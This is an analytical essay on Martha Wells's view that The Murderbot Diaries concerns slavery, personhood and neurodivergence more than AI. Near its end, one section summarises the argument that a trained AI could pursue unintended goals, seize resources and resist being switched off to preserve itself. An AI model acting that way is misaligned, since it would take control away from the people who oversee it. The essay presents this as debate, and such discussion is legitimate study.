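# Martha Wells's view that The Murderbot Diaries is not really about AI

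## What is Murderbot, and what has Martha Wells said the books are about?

*The Murderbot Diaries* is a series of science fiction novellas and novels by the American writer Martha Wells. Its narrator is a company-owned security robot made partly of human tissue. It has secretly disabled the device that forced it to obey. It calls itself Murderbot, goes by the pronoun "it", and spends as much time as it can watching television serials.

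In most of the interviews Wells has given about the books since 2017, she talks less about robots than about slavery, who counts as a person, and her own anxiety and depression. More recently she has said that the chatbots companies now sell as artificial intelligence are not the kind of machine she writes about. But she has also called Murderbot "an AI" more than once, and said she wanted to work out what such a being would want.

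### The author and the series

Wells comes from Fort Worth, Texas, and has a degree in anthropology, according to *Martha Wells* (2024), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*. Her first novel, *The Element of Fire*, came out in 1993, and for more than twenty years she wrote mainly fantasy, plus a few *Star Wars* and *Stargate Atlantis* tie-ins. In a 2021 interview, *Martha Wells on writing an anxious, relatable killbot*, she told Liptak that HarperCollins dropped her in the 2000s and that no publisher would take her next book for two years. She said she was getting ready to give up when one finally did.

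Wells got the idea for Murderbot as she was finishing a long fantasy series, and she wrote the story in 2016. She planned a short story with a sad ending. In Life's Library's *All Systems Red* (2020), a book club podcast, she told the host, Hank Green, that Murderbot died in her original version. In the first scene she wrote, a human scientist, Dr. Mensah, knocks on the door of the robot's cubicle to ask if it is all right. Wells called the knock a "transgressive action"; in the story's world, the robot counts as equipment.

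She liked the character too much to kill it, and the story grew into a novella, *All Systems Red*, which Tor.com published in May 2017. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards. Seven more books have followed: *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy* (all 2018), *Network Effect* (2020), *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), *System Collapse* (2023) and *Platform Decay* (2026). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, Martha* describes the books as light in tone but set in a harsh future that accepts debt slavery. Apple TV+ turned the first book into a television series in 2025, with Alexander Skarsgård as Murderbot, and a second season is on the way. In *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What’s Next for Murderbot* (Byrd, 2026), Wells says she has one more book planned under her contract and will then stop, at least for a while.

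### Constructs and the governor module

Murderbot is a construct, the books' term for a being that a company manufactures from machine parts and cloned human tissue. It has a human face and shape. Constructs come in several types. Murderbot is a SecUnit, or security unit, which does guard work, while ComfortUnits provide sex. The books also have bots, which contain no human tissue.

Many reviewers call Murderbot, which is half machine and half flesh, a cyborg. In Embedded's 2022 podcast episode *Robot Bechdel Test*, Wells had just conceded that it was technically a cyborg when the hosts objected that a cyborg is supposed to start out as a human being, which Murderbot never was. She immediately changed her mind. Wells is relaxed about labels. Around the time of publication she told Semel, in *Exclusive Interview*, that a SecUnit was "an android that's partially organic". A year later, in Breaking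 the Glass Slipper's *Five questions with Martha Wells* (2018), she called it "an AI that has some human neural tissue". This last description makes it hard to claim flatly that Wells never wrote about AI.

SecUnits belong to companies. Murderbot's owner, which it calls only "the company", is in effect an insurance firm that rents SecUnits to its clients to guard mines or protect expeditions on unexplored planets. In *All Systems Red*, an expedition has to take its supplies, including a SecUnit, from the company, whether or not the scientists like the arrangement. Wells told Green that the company makes more money from units that can act on their own, so it makes them more intelligent without considering what that does to the individuals.

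A governor module, a device inside the construct's body, keeps it under control. If the unit disobeys an order, the module punishes it with pain, and can also kill it. People in the books justify this on safety grounds, since they expect any SecUnit with free will to start murdering humans at once.

The module controls what a construct does but does not stop it from thinking. Wells told Green that all the SecUnits and ComfortUnits are conscious and "completely controlled". So Murderbot could already think and suffer before it hacked its module, and the hack meant that nothing would hurt it for disobeying. Wells has noticed that some readers describe the story as one about a machine becoming conscious, and she thinks they are avoiding the main point. Those readers will see one exceptional robot and miss that Wells has imagined a whole class of conscious beings under the same control.

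Slocombe and Dennis (2021) observe in their chapter *Enforcing Machine Ethics* that the governor module is central from the first paragraph of the series, where Murderbot remarks that it could have become a mass murderer after hacking the module but discovered the entertainment channels instead.

### The plot of *All Systems Red*

When the novella begins, Murderbot has been free for more than 35,000 hours, about four years, and has told nobody. It keeps working partly to hide this, because the company would destroy or erase a SecUnit it knew was out of control. Wells says fear also keeps it there, since it has never lived any other way and cannot imagine how it would manage.

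The company rents it to a small survey team from a place called Preservation, led by Dr. Mensah. A huge native animal attacks one of the scientists, and Murderbot saves her. The team then finds that someone has deleted the warnings about dangerous animals from its survey data, and that parts of its maps are missing. When a second expedition stops answering, Mensah's group goes to look and finds everyone there murdered. In the fighting, a hostile SecUnit plants a combat override module in Murderbot's neck. The module starts uploading instructions that would put Murderbot under the killers' command, but the scientists remove it before the upload finishes.

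Murderbot cannot protect the scientists and keep passing for an obedient machine, so its secret comes out. Gurathin, the only team member with computer augments in his brain, is the first to realise that the governor module no longer works. The scientists also learn that their SecUnit once killed 57 people, which is where its name comes from, though it only vaguely remembers the event. In the second book, the cause turns out to be malware, part of a rival mining operation's sabotage, that sent every SecUnit at the site berserk. After some argument, most of the team decides to trust Murderbot because of how it has behaved toward them.

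The murderers turn out to work for a corporation, GrayCris. Murderbot goes to them and pretends to bargain for its freedom, giving the scientists time to set off an emergency beacon. It is seriously injured shielding Mensah from the blast of the beacon's launch. It wakes up repaired, with its memories intact and the module still disabled. Mensah has bought its contract from the company and plans to take it home to Preservation, where it could live more or less as it liked.

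Murderbot slips away on a cargo ship instead of accepting the home it is offered. Readers have told Wells that they do not understand why, and she has given much the same answer each time. If it accepted the home, "it would still essentially be property", she said in New Books Network's *Martha Wells, "Rogue Protocol"* (2018). She told Green that going with Mensah would be "trading up to better captors". She acknowledged that the humans meant well but thought the offer was still somewhat patronising. Murderbot wanted to deal with them as an equal, and it no longer wanted anyone, however kind, to make its decisions.

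The first book's ending is probably its best support for Wells's own account of it. By the last pages, Murderbot has friends, safety and a disabled governor module, but it still lacks the standing of a free person, and Mensah cannot give it that by buying it. A story only about a machine escaping its controls could end without addressing this.

### The Corporation Rim, Preservation and ART

The company operates in the Corporation Rim, a region of space that competing corporations run for profit. These corporations strip planets and rely on indentured workers, whose contracts bind them to an employer, so humans there can also become something close to property. Preservation, which lies outside the Rim, is independent, fairly peaceful and much freer.

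Wells dislikes calling the Rim a dystopia or Preservation a utopia. In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she said that many people in the Rim get by, much as people do now, and that people on Preservation have prejudices, which they are at least working on. *Fugitive Telemetry* opens with a small example of that prejudice. Murderbot examines a dead body on Preservation's space station and reports that the victim died about four hours ago. The senior security officer wonders aloud how accurate that is, and then a human technician arrives with the same figure.

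The second book introduces ART, the mind that runs the research ship *Perihelion*. Murderbot gave it the nickname, which stands for Asshole Research Transport. Wells told Liptak that ART got only a few paragraphs of backstory in an early draft, until she saw that readers needed to watch the two of them meet. ART's makers designed it to be part of a team with humans, so it has been spared most of what Murderbot went through. The books treat ART as a person even though it has no human tissue, so the question about AI can't be avoided by saying that Murderbot counts as a person only because it is partly human.

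### Some terms, and a question that changed

*Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. *Personhood* is moral or legal standing, which means that a person counts for their own sake and nobody can own them. In the Corporation Rim, a SecUnit has sentience but not personhood. Real law grants a form of personhood to corporations, which are not sentient, and in 2025 Wells mentioned corporate personhood as a sign of how bad things could get. Being a person is also different from being human, and Murderbot insists that it is not human and does not want to be.

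Wells uses *machine intelligence* to mean a sentient artificial mind with a self of its own, which she says exists only in fiction. Because her definition requires sentience, a program could be extremely capable and still not qualify. Developers train a *large language model* on text to predict what comes next, and ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five and a half years after *All Systems Red*, so "about AI" meant something different when the novella was published. *Martha Wells’ New Series*, a 2017 notice by Slaughter on the fan news site File 770, included a blurb saying the novella "interrogates the roots of consciousness through Artificial Intelligence". A reader at the time would have thought of AI characters in other fiction, such as HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew, or Data, the android in *Star Trek* who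 wants to be human.

Wells was happy to place her book among stories about AI. In Amazing Stories' *Interview with Martha Wells, Author of the Murderbot Diaries* (2018), she said she had read and seen many stories about AIs that long to be human, and wanted to write about an AI that had no interest in becoming human. In 2025, *Scientific American* asked her whether ChatGPT, a commercial product that did not exist when she wrote the book, should count as a person.

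Her vocabulary changed over the same years. In 2018 and 2021 she readily called Murderbot an AI, but in later interviews she tended to say "machine intelligence". She was already using that phrase on *Embedded* in 2022, apparently some weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the change cannot simply be a reaction to chatbots. There are too few interviews to conclude more than that.

### Wells's main statements, by date

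"Not about AI" is a summary of what Wells has said over nine years. It is not a quotation from her.

- **2017**, to Semel, around publication: the heart of the story is "who gets to be a person and who doesn't".
- **April 2018**, to Breaking the Glass Slipper: "Stories about sentient AI are basically stories about people."
- **May 2021**, on public radio, in KBIA's *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI* (2021): she was after "what an AI would actually want to do".
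- **2022**, on the Embedded podcast: the idea she started from was a being that is enslaved, frees itself in secret and then has to reveal it.
- **February 2024**, in Locus: she used Murderbot to talk about her anxiety and depression after years of avoiding the subject.
- **April 2024**, in the Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University, which the blog post Elezea's *Author Martha Wells discusses the origins and meaning of Murderbot* (2024) quotes: she thought she was writing about "slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy".
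- **2025**, in Scientific American: "Murderbot is a machine intelligence, and ChatGPT is not."
- **May 2026**, to Byrd, for the magazine *Reactor*: the progress of the series now closely follows Murderbot's mental health.

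## Why does Wells call it a story about slavery?

Wells made her fullest case in April 2024, when she gave the Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University (2024). She told the audience that many people had read *All Systems Red* as "a cute robot story". She found this very weird, because she thought she had written about slavery, personhood and bodily autonomy. She added that humans have always been good at ignoring things they don't want to notice.

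*Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy* (Grossberg, 2025) quotes one of Wells's examples. A major publication's reviewer of the second book, *Artificial Condition*, wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. "Maybe that was too subtle," Wells said of the book's ComfortUnit, a character Murderbot calls a sexbot.

Plenty of readers did notice the slavery theme. When Freethought Blogs' *You've all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) reproduced parts of the lecture, one commenter was mystified by Wells's complaint because the theme seemed obvious. Wells and the commenter could both be right, since Murderbot is funny and keen to change the subject, and a reader can notice the slavery on page one and not think about it again.

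### From *R.U.R.* to the killer robot

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them as cheap workers. The robots eventually revolt and kill every human except one, a builder they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

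Wells said in the lecture that Čapek was against enslaving sentient beings and "pretty clear on that point". In her view, many later writers kept the revolt but dropped his objection to slavery. Their stories assume that humans have the right to create a sentient being purely to serve them. The machine objects violently, and brave humans have to destroy it. She repeated the argument in an essay for *New Scientist* about what a machine intelligence might want, and added that the rampage then serves to justify the enslavement. This reasoning is circular, since the machine rages because humans enslaved it, and the audience takes the rage as proof that humans were right to keep it enslaved.

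Like the stories Wells criticises, *R.U.R.* ends in a massacre; the difference is whom Čapek blames for it. By that measure, some of the best-known revolt stories resemble Čapek's. K. Eason points out in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) that Ridley Scott's film presents its artificial people as slave labour and leaves the audience rooting for them. Wells claims only that many stories follow the pattern she criticises, and in 2018 she named an exception, the computer in *WarGames* that would rather play games than start a nuclear war.

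Wells takes the next part of her argument from Ann Leckie, whose novel *Ancillary Justice* is narrated by the mind of a former warship. In the passage Wells quoted (also reproduced on Freethought Blogs), Leckie calls the "AI takes over" plot "essentially a slave revolt story" told against the slaves. The slaves are defending their lives or want to be treated as sentient beings, but the plot makes them super-strong villains who threaten humanity. Leckie thinks this does harm outside fiction because it sets a pattern for how people react to real oppressed groups who ask for justice.

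Wells was already paraphrasing Leckie in April 2018, when Breaking the Glass Slipper asked her why dangerous AIs are so popular. She began by saying that stories about sentient AI are basically stories about people, then added that they "may not be human people". She meant that such characters count as people whatever they are made of, rather than standing in for humans, so writers who treat them as disposable need an excuse and can create one by making them evil.

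Leckie (2017) gave a longer version in *Vericon 2016 GoH Speech*, a convention speech that she later posted online. She argues that people use stories as templates for judging situations quickly, usually without realising it. She describes being stranded at night with a flat tyre in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. Residents offered to change the tyre, a cashier let her into a locked booth to phone for help, and customers kept asking if she was all right. The tow truck driver then told her she was lucky nothing had happened. Leckie, who is white, admits that she had expected trouble too. She blames that expectation on a story in which oppressed people will do to their oppressors what the oppressors did to them. She says that people have died because of this story, including a young Black woman who was shot after knocking on a stranger's door for help.

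Her anecdote is good evidence that the fear exists and can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence that robot stories help cause it. White Americans feared slave revolts long before anyone had written about robots, and Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* argues that stories of robot rebellion give an outlet to white anxieties that already existed. The stories probably both draw on the fear and keep it familiar. Leckie asks only that writers know they are using the plot, not that they stop using it.

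### Why the owners are afraid

In the *New Scientist* essay, Wells attributes the Rim's fear of SecUnits without a working governor module more to guilt than to anything else. She writes that the enslavers know "on some level" that it is wrong to use sentient beings as disposable tools. They know they would want revenge if anyone did the same to them, so they assume the constructs want it too.

Real slaveholders sometimes wrote this way. In an 1820 letter about slavery, Thomas Jefferson said Americans had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold him nor safely let him go. He put justice in one scale and self-preservation in the other. Jefferson knew that slavery was unjust but still argued that the danger of ending it was a reason to go slowly.

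People in the Rim have simpler reasons than guilt to fear SecUnits, though. SecUnits have guns built into their arms and have massacred people. Popular serials also use rogue SecUnits as villains, so even someone who felt no guilt could learn to fear them from watching.

The plot supports Wells on a narrower point by showing that a heavily armed SecUnit is more dangerous when it will obey whoever gets hold of its controls than when nobody commands it. In both of the mass killings central to the first two books, the SecUnits kill because somebody has tampered with them, using malware in one case and combat override modules in the other. Neither group had freed itself. Most people in the Rim never learn this, so they still fear free SecUnits more.

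### Equipment, indenture and guardians

In Reactor's *The Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), Alex Brown discusses the fight in which a hostile SecUnit forces an override module into Murderbot. Brown reads it less as an action scene than as an expression of Murderbot's rage at losing control of its own body. The attacker strips off much of Murderbot's armour and alters Murderbot without its consent, which Brown thinks hurts it more than the injuries do. Wells had built this scene around bodily autonomy seven years before she used the phrase in her lecture.

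Some humans in the Rim are also unfree, and the company used unfree constructs like Murderbot to guard them. Some of Murderbot's earlier contracts were at mining colonies, where its job was to keep indentured workers under control. Wells says the companies there see employees as "only slightly less discardable" than constructs and bots. The workers were frightened and angry, and they hurt one another and, when they had the chance, the constructs.

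Eason notes that indenture in the Rim can pass down through generations. She also says that companies control humans through economic pressure and constructs through force. The plot of Wells's *System Collapse* (2023) would be about slavery even without robots. A corporation called Barish-Estranza arrives at a planet in trouble and plans to take the colonists away as unpaid workers if it can't have the planet.

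Leckie finds it "kind of icky" when the slaves in a story are machines and the masters are human, since the comparison puts real enslaved people in the place of something non-human. The Murderbot books are open to the same complaint. But Wells includes humans among the victims as well as the masters, and she doesn't ask Murderbot to become human, or to seem human, before it deserves freedom.

Dr. Mensah's purchase of Murderbot at the end of *All Systems Red* is the hardest case to describe as slavery, because she means well and nobody will hurt Murderbot again. But under Preservation's law, a construct must have a human guardian. Brown quotes Murderbot's observation that "guardian was a nicer word than owner". Eason thinks the arrangement is partly meant to comfort the humans, who keep some supervisory control, and she concludes that Murderbot would not be free on Preservation even without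 a governor module.

In 1846 British supporters bought the freedom of Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist who had escaped from slavery eight years before. Some fellow abolitionists objected that paying an owner conceded his right to own a man, but Douglass defended the purchase, which made him legally free. Mensah also had to deal with an owner, and it is hard to see how else she could have got Murderbot away from the company. The trouble with the offer is that Preservation would then put her in charge of Murderbot.

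Wells has connected this to the present mainly through corporations. Speaking to Scientific American in 2025, she objected to the idea that a corporation is "somehow more of a person than an actual human individual". Her example was private plans to settle Mars, which she expects to produce a paradise for some billionaires and their circle, served by indentured workers, and the opposite for everyone else. She said that setting such things in the far future lets readers think about them without feeling that they are watching the news.

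Readers with opposed politics have used the slavery theme to claim the books for their side. Eason sees an attack on capitalism. Grossberg, writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, sees a defence of self-ownership against anyone who uses force, including lawless corporations. The society made the first four novellas a joint finalist for its best novel award. The governor module supports both readings, but Eason's fits indenture better. The Rim's companies hold most of their human workers through contracts and debt, and they are hardly lawless when they have so much influence over the law.

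### What if the servant is willing?

The wrong done to Murderbot is easy to see because it never agreed to its work and the company had to keep it obedient by threatening it with pain through a governor module. In the lecture, Wells objected more broadly to the idea that humans may make a sentient being whose "only reason and purpose" is to serve them. A company could do that without a governor module if it built a being that loved to serve.

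The commenter on Freethought Blogs who found the theme obvious also asked why anyone would build a machine for a job and make it able to resent that job. In the books, the company did this because it was careless in its pursuit of profit. A more careful company might be able to build a machine that doesn't resent its work.

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks this could be permissible. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), he considers robots with minds comparable to ours that are designed to want to do work people find unpleasant. Unlike a slave, who works against their will, a robot that loves doing laundry does what it most wants to do. Its designer hasn't brainwashed it, because it had no earlier wishes to overwrite. It can't complain that it has missed a better life, because it wouldn't have existed without the design. Humans don't choose their basic desires either; they get them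 from evolution and upbringing.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would allow someone to engineer human beings who love drudgery. Petersen first replied that few moral theories can easily explain why engineering such people would be wrong, and that the available explanations fail when applied to robots. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012) he went further, arguing that designing such people would be permissible whether they were artificial or organic. Readers who find that conclusion intolerable have a reason to look for a mistake in the argument.

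In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an artificial being with a mind like ours would deserve the same moral consideration as a human. Its makers would owe it more because they made it, much as parents owe their children more than they owe strangers. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) applies this argument to cheerful servants. One example is a conscious space probe designed to want to die on a mission into the sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the makers have wronged the probe even though it gets what it wants, because they built a being with the same worth as a human that places almost no value on its own life.

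They propose that designers give such beings enough self-respect to recognise their own moral worth, and enough freedom to explore values other than the ones their makers installed. Designers could still make a robot that likes laundry, but not one that would burn to death to save a shirt or that could never wonder whether there was more to life than its work.

The disagreement is about whether someone can be wronged without being frustrated or made worse off. Petersen's argument works only if this is impossible, or almost never happens. Schwitzgebel and Garza seem to have the stronger position, partly because the employer chooses the worker's desires. A person's contentment is ordinarily some evidence that others are treating them fairly, but contentment that the employer designed into the worker is evidence only that the design worked.

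The Murderbot books can't settle this, since their narrator is so plainly unwilling, but ART, the ship's mind, is closer to the disputed case. ART is fond of the humans its makers designed it to work with, but it also has its own opinions and a very high view of its own worth. Eason describes ART offering to alter Murderbot's body so that Murderbot can pass as human, which is illegal in the Rim, and leaving the choice to Murderbot. Wells evidently doesn't think that making a mind for a purpose is always wrong, and the word "only" in the lecture's phrase "only reason and purpose" supports that reading.

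### Does this answer the fear of an AI takeover?

If stories about killer robots are really about slave revolts, people who worry about AI taking over may just be repeating the story. Leckie comes close to saying so. She argues that people assume smart machines will think as humans do, so fears about AI are really fears about other people. She calls the slave revolt a dangerous model for serious predictions.

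Wells is right that predicting machines will rise up because humans have mistreated them assumes that machines can suffer and hold grudges. But she also dismisses Elon Musk's suggestion that a superintelligent spam filter might kill all humans because that is the most efficient way to get rid of spam. That example is different because the danger comes from a goal that someone specified badly and the filter's ability to carry it out, not from oppression or revenge.

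The main argument today for worrying about takeover is of this second kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a blunt version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Companies don't write an AI's goals line by line. They train it until it performs well, and it may end up pursuing something that nobody intended. Whatever it pursues, it will usually do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. An AI far more capable than humans could take those resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and people would die because they were in the way.

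That argument doesn't depend on the AI being resentful or sentient. An AI "wants" something in the relevant sense if it reliably steers towards it, as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Many people think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident, and one can dispute whether training would produce such goals or whether any AI could win the contest. Pointing out that older robot stories are slave revolts doesn't bear on either question. Wells's lecture was about the stories, and her criticism of them is sound.

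Wells and Yudkowsky and Soares all discuss self-preservation. In her 2018 paraphrase of Leckie, Wells described the AIs in these plots as "just trying to survive". For Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI may resist being switched off simply because it can't reach its goal once it is off. The behaviour could look the same in both cases. Wells's moral complaint applies in full if the AI is someone who would lose their life, and not at all otherwise, though the machine might be equally dangerous either way.

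## Is Murderbot a portrait of a human mind or an imagined machine?

Wells has described Murderbot as both. She gave it her own anxiety and depression, but she also set out to imagine what a machine would want, without assuming it had to want what humans want. These aims conflict, because the more of herself Wells puts into the character, the less reason readers have to think its wishes are a machine's.

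### Anxiety, depression and control

"Murderbot's interior voice is very similar to my own," Wells told Locus, adding that it is personal to her in a way many of her other characters are not. In a KBIA radio interview, she said she had dealt with depression and anxiety all her life.

Wells had written unhappy outsiders before. Moon, the hero of her fantasy series *The Books of the Raksura*, has lived for years cut off from his species, and readers told her his depression was very accurate. The hosts of Embedded pointed out that Moon and Murderbot could both kill everyone around them, generally protect people instead, and are sure they don't belong anywhere. Wells said this was probably intentional, but also just "my psychology". People have mocked her for giving all her characters anxiety, which she suggested comes from her own.

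Wells had agoraphobia when she was growing up, and she told Green on Life's Library that she drew on it for Murderbot's fear of leaving the company. She also drew on her anger about the state of the world in 2016.

Wells has had anxiety all her life, but she gives Murderbot's anxiety a cause. Green asked whether the company might have built it in to make SecUnits better guards. Wells didn't think so. She blamed the pressure of the governor module and the situation of SecUnits, who are intelligent enough to understand what is happening to them but can do nothing about it. Murderbot is less sure. In a passage of *All Systems Red* that Reactor quotes, it blames its awkwardness with humans on itself ("it's me") rather than on its hacked module or on them. But the reason it gives sounds much like a result of its situation: everyone knows it is a horrifying murderbot, which makes them nervous,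 which makes it more nervous.

Years of control have also left Murderbot without some ordinary skills. Wells explained this to Sarah Wendell on the podcast *Smart Podcast, Trashy Books* in 2026, while discussing Three, another freed SecUnit. In *Platform Decay*, Three wanders off from a rescue mission to explore an enormous space station, freeing other SecUnits as it goes. Wells said that someone who has been "so controlled" all their life has never had to learn which ideas are good ones. They act on an idea and then have to keep going because they have left themselves no way out. She said Murderbot still has this trouble with impulse control. Her explanation is a believable account of what captivity does to a mind, whether or not that mind is artificial.

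Wells told Byrd that she didn't originally organise the series around Murderbot's mental health, but that its progress now sets the course of the books. In *Platform Decay*, Murderbot is recovering from the events of the previous two novels with the help of a mental health module that makes it stop now and then to check its emotional state. Wells thinks Murderbot has now reached "a really good place", which might be a good point to end the series. Treating its recovery as a reason to stop suggests that she is interested in more than what machines are like.

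### What readers saw, and what Wells said

Many readers thought Murderbot was autistic before Wells had said anything similar about herself. In *Murderbot an Autistic-Coded Robot Done Right* (2022), Josephs describes recognising it from the earliest pages. Murderbot has an all-absorbing interest in its serials and hates being touched, even by people it likes. It dislikes eye contact so much that it will hack a security camera to see a person's face without looking at them. Josephs, who is autistic, would do the same "in a heartbeat". The offer of a home on Preservation was also familiar. Josephs has spent a lifetime among non-autistic people who would agree that autistic people can make their own decisions but still make decisions for them.

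A few months later the hosts of Embedded asked Wells whether she had autism in mind. She said no. Murderbot isn't human, so she didn't think "our diagnoses" would apply to it. But she immediately added that part of its perspective was how her own mind works, and that she was not neurotypical. She hadn't thought Murderbot's way of thinking was very different until people told her so.

By May 2025, Wells had told *New Scientist* in a video interview that writing about Murderbot's emotions had led to a discovery about herself. The Cultural Gutter's note from that month, *I didn’t know how non-neurotypical I was until Murderbot*, takes its title from the interview. She told *Scientific American* the same year that she had known about her anxiety, but "I didn't know I probably had autism" until she wrote the story and people began asking her how she had portrayed neurodiversity so well. She had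 been thinking, "This is the way I think people think."

*I Don't Want to Be Human* (Anderson, 2024), an article in a journal of autistic culture, describes Wells as first resisting readers' diagnosis and later acknowledging a neurodivergent identity. That is roughly right, although the *Embedded* answer contains both the resistance and the acknowledgement. The main change afterwards was in what she knew about herself. She didn't tell *Scientific American* that she had meant Murderbot to be autistic, or that a human diagnosis fits a construct after all.

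Anderson also compares the governor module to masking, which means hiding autistic traits to pass as typical. The comparison arguably fits the four years after the hack even better, when the module can no longer punish Murderbot but it still passes for an obedient SecUnit out of fear. The module is more like whatever taught a person to mask. One commenter on Josephs's article likened the module to treatments that punish autistic people for behaving abnormally. Another, who was diagnosed with autism at 43, wrote that he had masked for so long that he still does it by instinct.

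Other readers see different human experiences in Murderbot. *Life Lessons from a Murderbot* (2023) jokes that disabling the module is coming out to yourself as trans, after which you have to work out what you want rather than what you are supposed to want. Reid, who writes about the series as a queer autistic scholar, points to Murderbot's difficulty with humans who expect it to have a gender. These readings are compatible with each other and with the one about slavery. Wells thinks so many people recognise themselves in Murderbot because readers respond to specific feelings. She told Scientific American that genre writers often make a character generic so that more readers can identify with it, and that this is a mistake.

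### Is it insulting to make the robot autistic?

Josephs explains why many autistic people dislike autistic-coded robots on principle. Calling autistic people robots is an old insult that implies they have no feelings and can't love anyone. People who believe this have less reason to be kind to autistic people or to worry about hurting them. A lovable robot with recognisably autistic habits could keep that idea going.

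Josephs replies that it depends on the reason the story gives for respecting the robot. Data in *Star Trek* writes poetry and adopts a cat, and viewers are meant to warm to him because he is nearly human. To Josephs, this resembles the well-meant claim that autistic people are just like everybody else, which leaves out the ones who plainly aren't. Murderbot never starts to think of itself as human. In *Exit Strategy*, when Dr. Mensah tells it that people tend to assume a construct's ultimate goal is to become human, it answers, "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard."

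Wells gives the same respect to bots that are much less like people. Many of the transport ships' pilots communicate only in strings of code, so Murderbot can't chat with them, though it can watch a film with them. In *Artificial Condition* a virus deletes one of these pilots, and Josephs reads the scene as a murder. This matters to Josephs because many autistic people speak little or not at all, and other people often assume from this that they can't think.

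Loughrey is more cautious in her review of the television series, *A newly liberated psyche comes to understand itself in warm, funny Murderbot*. She sees a real danger of dehumanisation when a non-autistic person draws the comparison, and she doubts that such robots do much to change how non-autistic audiences think about autism, since those audiences rarely notice the coding. She mostly values the comfort that autistic viewers get from seeing a little of their own world. Anderson, quoted in *Murderbot Gets Us In Ways Humans Don’t*, makes a similar point about readers, saying that the books represent neurodivergent people in a way that "centers their experience, rather than a neurotypical one".

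Loughrey also theorises that autistic-coded robots come from writers who want a character to seem not quite human, look for behaviour that strikes them as odd, and settle on neurodivergent behaviour. If so, Wells did the reverse. She gave a machine what she took to be an ordinary mind, rather than choosing autistic traits to make Murderbot seem mechanical. That makes the books a poor example of what the objection is about, though a careless reader could still conclude from them that autistic people are like robots.

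### Working out what a machine would want

Wells put a good deal of work into making Murderbot more than a disguised human. In her *New Scientist* essay, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, she says that one of her goals was to think about what a machine intelligence would want, as opposed to what humans think it would want, though she concedes that there is "no real way to know". She had described the same goal on the radio in 2021.

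She tries to keep to this goal when she revises. She told Embedded that drafts sometimes "go off the rails", and that she then usually finds she has had Murderbot dealing too much with humans. She gets the story back on course by remembering that Murderbot's world is the world of machine intelligences. She evidently has to resist writing about its dealings with humans, since the first scene she wrote for the series showed a human knocking on Murderbot's door.

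Wells has said that some people want the bots to be "too human". Her example was a reader who wondered whether Murderbot would ever ask ART its name, which Wells thought would have been a very human thing to do. Bots' names are the numerical addresses they use to communicate, so each bot sees the other's name as soon as they connect and has no need to ask. This detail follows from how the characters are connected, and it is hard to find anything in anxiety, autism or slavery that it could stand for.

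Murderbot always separates humans from augmented humans, who have technology in their bodies. Wells told Green on Life's Library that the humans don't think of this as a division. Murderbot does because an augmented human was more likely to discover that it had hacked its module. Murderbot also thinks faster than people and can watch several cameras at once, which makes the fight scenes very laborious to write. Wells could cut off its camera access whenever it became inconvenient, but she regards that as cheating.

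Wells told Liptak that she had done very little research on artificial intelligence and had relied on her years as a programmer, when she managed systems and built databases. She remembered updates that destroyed everything because somebody had released them unfinished. Her machines are a programmer's idea of what it might be like to be the machine running the software.

Wells advises new writers to "run your software on somebody else's hardware", meaning they should ask what they would do if they had the character's abilities and problems. She told Green, as an example, that in a dangerous situation she would be too scared to do anything, whereas Murderbot might be just as scared but could also break into a system or look through a camera somewhere else. This is probably the best short description of how the two sides of Murderbot fit together, since the fear is Wells's own and she works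 out the rest from what a SecUnit can do.

### Television or a rampage

The method is easiest to see in the choice that opens the series, when the freed Murderbot watches television instead of killing people.

Wells has explained Murderbot's devotion to serials by her own state of mind. She told Liptak that in 2016 she was angry and very depressed and did not want to be in the world she was living in. Streaming services offered another world at any hour, and she thought that if she were a "semi-mechanical being" connected to all that entertainment, she would do nothing but watch it. On KBIA she said it was easy to imagine someone "mentally tortured" finding the serials and falling into them to stay sane. In 2026 she told Byrd that she copes the way Murderbot does.

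She told Liptak in the same answer that she had also wanted to look at what an artificial intelligence would want. Her *New Scientist* essay explains the choice from within the story. Murderbot has never made a decision about its own behaviour, and freedom overwhelms it. It doesn't know where to go, or whether there is anywhere its owners wouldn't hunt it down. So it first searches the feed, the Corporation Rim's version of the internet, without a human supervising it, and finds the shows there. They distract it from a life that is still harsh, and it could no longer watch them if it went on a rampage.

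The shows are also useful to Murderbot, which has seen humans only at their worst in the mining colonies. The serials give it some context for how people behave the rest of the time and for its own emotions, and it borrows from their plots when it has to plan a rescue. It also consumes entertainment at a machine's pace. By the start of *All Systems Red*, it has got through roughly an hour of entertainment for every hour since the hack, while also working.

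This is only half convincing as an answer to what a machine would want. Wells makes a good case that a freed machine needn't want revenge or want to be human, the two wishes that writers most often give it. But she had to replace those wishes with something, and she used her own way of getting through 2016. A being with no history of fear wouldn't need comforting, and it might not care for stories written by and for humans. Wells's defence, on Embedded, is that Murderbot was designed to deal with humans and has never belonged to a society of machines, so everything it has learned comes from humans. That makes television a plausible thing for Murderbot to want, but it is little guide to what machines in general would want.

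### Neural tissue

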